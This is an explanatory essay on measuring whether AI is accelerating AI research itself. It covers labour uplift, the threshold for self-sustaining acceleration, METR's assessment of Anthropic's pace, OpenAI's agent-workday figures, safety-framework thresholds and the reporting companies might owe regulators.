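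AI can do much of the work without speeding up progress proportionally. Human reviewers became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Progress can also speed up without sustaining itself. Suppose new AI tools immediately double the pace of a company's software progress, but its tools, staff and chips then stay the same. If λ is 1, β is 0.72 and software previously doubled every 4.5 months, the pace falls back to its old level after 4.5 months because ideas get harder to find.

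### A condition for partly automated research

The central concept in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, is "self-sustaining acceleration", which they define as AI systems being able to accelerate progress without growth in any input from outside the loop, such as human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues treat this as a necessary condition for a software intelligence explosion.

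The research equation makes the definition measurable. While people still do part of the research, AI contributes through the labour uplift, the factor by which it multiplies what researchers get done. If staff and chips are held fixed, only a rising uplift can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency brings more than 1/r doublings of the uplift, where r is the return to labour alone.

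If r is 1.4, the uplift has to rise by at least 64 percent each time software efficiency doubles for the loop to sustain itself. If r is 0.32, the figure Ho and Whitfill derived from OpenAI's budget, the uplift has to rise almost ninefold. Once AI does all the research, the uplift doubles whenever efficiency does, so the loop sustains itself under the usual condition that r exceeds 1.

This condition depends on how much the uplift grows with each software doubling, not on its current size. A company whose researchers work ten times as fast as they would without AI is below the threshold if that factor has stopped growing. If r is 1.4, a company with an uplift of only 1.5 is above the threshold as long as its uplift grows 70 percent with each software doubling.

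### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's share of 26 percent, up from 1 percent five months earlier, counts only work that AI did with at most high-level supervision. The share is much larger under a looser definition. Chan and colleagues report that by May, AI was writing over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved.

In the task model, a share of 26 percent would at most double research output. The actual uplift could be larger, because AI also helps people with much of the other 74 percent. The share's rapid rise is better evidence of feedback than its level, since the loop sustains itself only if the uplift keeps growing. The share would be more useful if Anthropic also published how much faster the work gets done.

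OpenAI instead compares how long its agents run with how long its people work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June its agents had run for less time in total than its people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio equals about 25 hours per human workday. One agent running around the clock, or six agents running for four hours each, could nearly supply that.

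Running time is an input, and an agent that spends a night on a failed approach adds as much to the total as one that finds an improvement. OpenAI also reports that over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but researchers also had far more chips. Li and colleagues therefore class these figures as operational indicators rather than estimates of effective research labour or of r.

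Naam found that AI has a far shorter time horizon on OpenAI's internal work than METR's trend implies, which is a reason to read such totals sceptically. Agents can run for many hours a day and still need frequent help, and the people who help them may limit the pace of research.

Counting code has similar problems. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated from the code output of Anthropic's researchers that AI had plausibly more than doubled their productivity. One set of assumptions gave a factor of 2.33 to 2.66. METR listed reasons why the true figure could be lower. AI may use more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and researchers may be producing code of little value that nobody would have written before. They may also enjoy using AI to build things that don't advance their research.

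### How much faster progress has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on the pace of progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

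The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

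METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the added 1.0, so the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI then makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). Lifland and colleagues used the same factor in their November forecast. If the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, the factor is about 1.3.

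Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

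A better training method could make AI progress speed up. Epoch AI found that two separate straight lines best fitted progress since 2023, one for models trained to reason at length and one for the others. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. People could have produced this change without help from AI. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well, so we can't tell from the public data whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

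Benchmark results also arrive late. In another July note, METR (2026) calls acceleration in capabilities a lagging measure, because nobody can observe it until a company has built a more capable model. If research sped up sharply in October, the evidence might not appear until the next major training run finished.

### Working back from the pace to the uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons in three steps.

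1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to 2.5 or 3 times its old pace. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two have equal weight, the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speed-up, so between 4 and 9.
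3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. After several months of it, keeping up the pace takes a larger uplift, perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, which fits but is only weak support. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that respondents to such surveys are often badly calibrated.

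The second step is also disputed. When its staff reported an uplift of about 4, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects that estimate, arguing that making researchers 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace. The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Tripling the speed of software progress requires an uplift of 9 if that weight is one half, 27 if it is one third and 39 if it is 0.3.

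The third step is the most relevant to the tipping threshold. In the opening example, a one-off improvement in tools doubled the pace of progress. Even if the company keeps adding staff and chips at the rate that used to hold progress steady, the pace falls to only 15 percent above the old one after a year. So if Anthropic's pace has stayed doubled because of AI, the uplift from AI must have grown. This is evidence of feedback, but Anthropic's staff and compute were also growing, and the uplift may not have grown fast enough to maintain the pace without that growth.

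The two staff figures allow a rough test. An increase in uplift from 4 to 12 is 1.6 doublings. If software efficiency doubled three times over the same period, each software doubling produced roughly half a doubling of the uplift, and the loop sustains itself only if r for labour alone is above 1.9. If software efficiency doubled twice, an r of 1.3 is enough. Estimates of this r range from about 0.3 to 2.7, depending on how modellers divide the credit between labour and compute. Even with generous uplift figures, whether the loop sustains itself depends on r, which nobody has measured well.

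In September, Chan and colleagues, citing Cunningham and colleagues, judged that productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold but that gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's assessment, published five weeks later, makes it more plausible that gains were approaching the threshold, but it is also compatible with a company having already crossed it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra goes further, writing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence does not show whether the acceleration would compound without more staff and chips.

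### How many discoveries it takes to detect acceleration

An observer with perfect records would still need time. The test that Li and colleagues devised for telling steady from accelerating progress assumes that the observer knows the initial rate and the acceleration to look for. At an error rate of 5 percent, the number of improvements needed is roughly

3.19 ÷ ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = 0.39 × ln(1 + h)

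Here h is the proportional gain from each improvement, and 0.39 is λ − β in the worked example, where r is 1.39. If each improvement is 5 percent, ℓ is 0.019 and the observer needs about 45 improvements, by which time software has improved ninefold. The 5 percent row below comes from the formula, and the other rows use Li and colleagues' exact counts.

| Each improvement adds | Improvements needed | Gain in A by then | Average months elapsed | Average months left before the asymptote |
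|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 5% | about 45 | 9-fold | 9.7 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Acceleration is easiest to detect early when progress comes in many small steps. A company that logs every 1 percent gain could recognise it with most of the time still left, but an outsider who sees only major releases would have far less warning.

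Real observers don't know the initial rate. Li and colleagues expect, though they haven't proved it, that such an observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements as someone who does know it. If each improvement raises A by 5 percent, that means about 71 improvements, or a 32-fold rise in A. No fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every acceleration, however slight.

Detection also covers only the range of A reached so far, and Ord shows that this can't settle whether growth is singular. Suppose a company's software has improved tenfold along the A^1.39 curve. If the speed of progress is proportional to A from then on, growth becomes exponential and the asymptote disappears, but the records up to that point are the same either way. The tipping threshold is easier to test because it concerns the loop's current behavior. But a loop can drop back below it, as happens in under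 five months in Davidson and Houlden's median run.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have written their own thresholds for automated research into their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in July 2026, has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

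- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress and its cause. A company could meet it through a one-off gain that later fades, with r well below 1. A company could also pass the tipping threshold months before meeting Anthropic's. In the worked example, the loop sustains itself from the first day, but the pace takes 8.3 months to double, which is half the time to the asymptote.

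The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it contributes as much to the work as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If the worked example started at the 2024 pace, progress would become five times as fast after 13.3 months. Only 3.3 months would then remain before the asymptote, which may be too little time for OpenAI to confirm that the pace had lasted.

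Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is already in dispute. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company's private report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that exceeding 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and thinks the company already has.

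A 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a precise cutoff leaves the company a lot of room for judgement. A policy could reduce this problem by setting the trigger lower, for example at the point where a factor of 2 is no longer unlikely.

### What companies would have to report

Besides the division of research spending, the reporting rules that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider would cover the extent of research automation and the pace of progress. OpenAI also says that it and other companies should have to track their progress towards self-improving AI publicly. To judge whether the loop sustains itself, outsiders would need at least the following:

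- **Inputs.** Monthly figures for research staff, training compute, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers would let outsiders separate the effect of AI from that of growing resources.
- **Automation.** The share of work that AI does is comparable over time only if the company keeps the same list of tasks and the same weights.
- **Labour uplift.** Timing people on real research tasks with current and older AI systems would be more reliable than asking them how much faster they feel.
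- **Improvements.** A dated log of each adopted improvement, with its measured effect on efficiency, would make acceleration visible much sooner than model releases do.
- **Generation times.** These show how close each kind of round is to its minimum length.

Much of this information is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate. Chan and colleagues propose that companies give it to governments and third-party auditors, who could use it without publishing it.

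A company could also test the threshold more directly by freezing one research team's staff and total compute, and letting the team use better AI systems only if they took no more compute to train than the old ones. If the team's progress kept accelerating, its loop would be sustaining itself. Comparing it with a second team that had the same budget but only the old AI systems would show how much of the first team's progress came from the better AI.

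The freeze would have to cover all of the team's compute. OpenAI reports that when it restricted work on its Astra model in August, the compute allocated to such models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of what Astra lost. The team would also have to do without new ideas from the rest of the company, because growing staff and compute would have helped produce them. If each improvement were 5 percent and the loop were as strong as in the worked example, the test would take nearly ten months.
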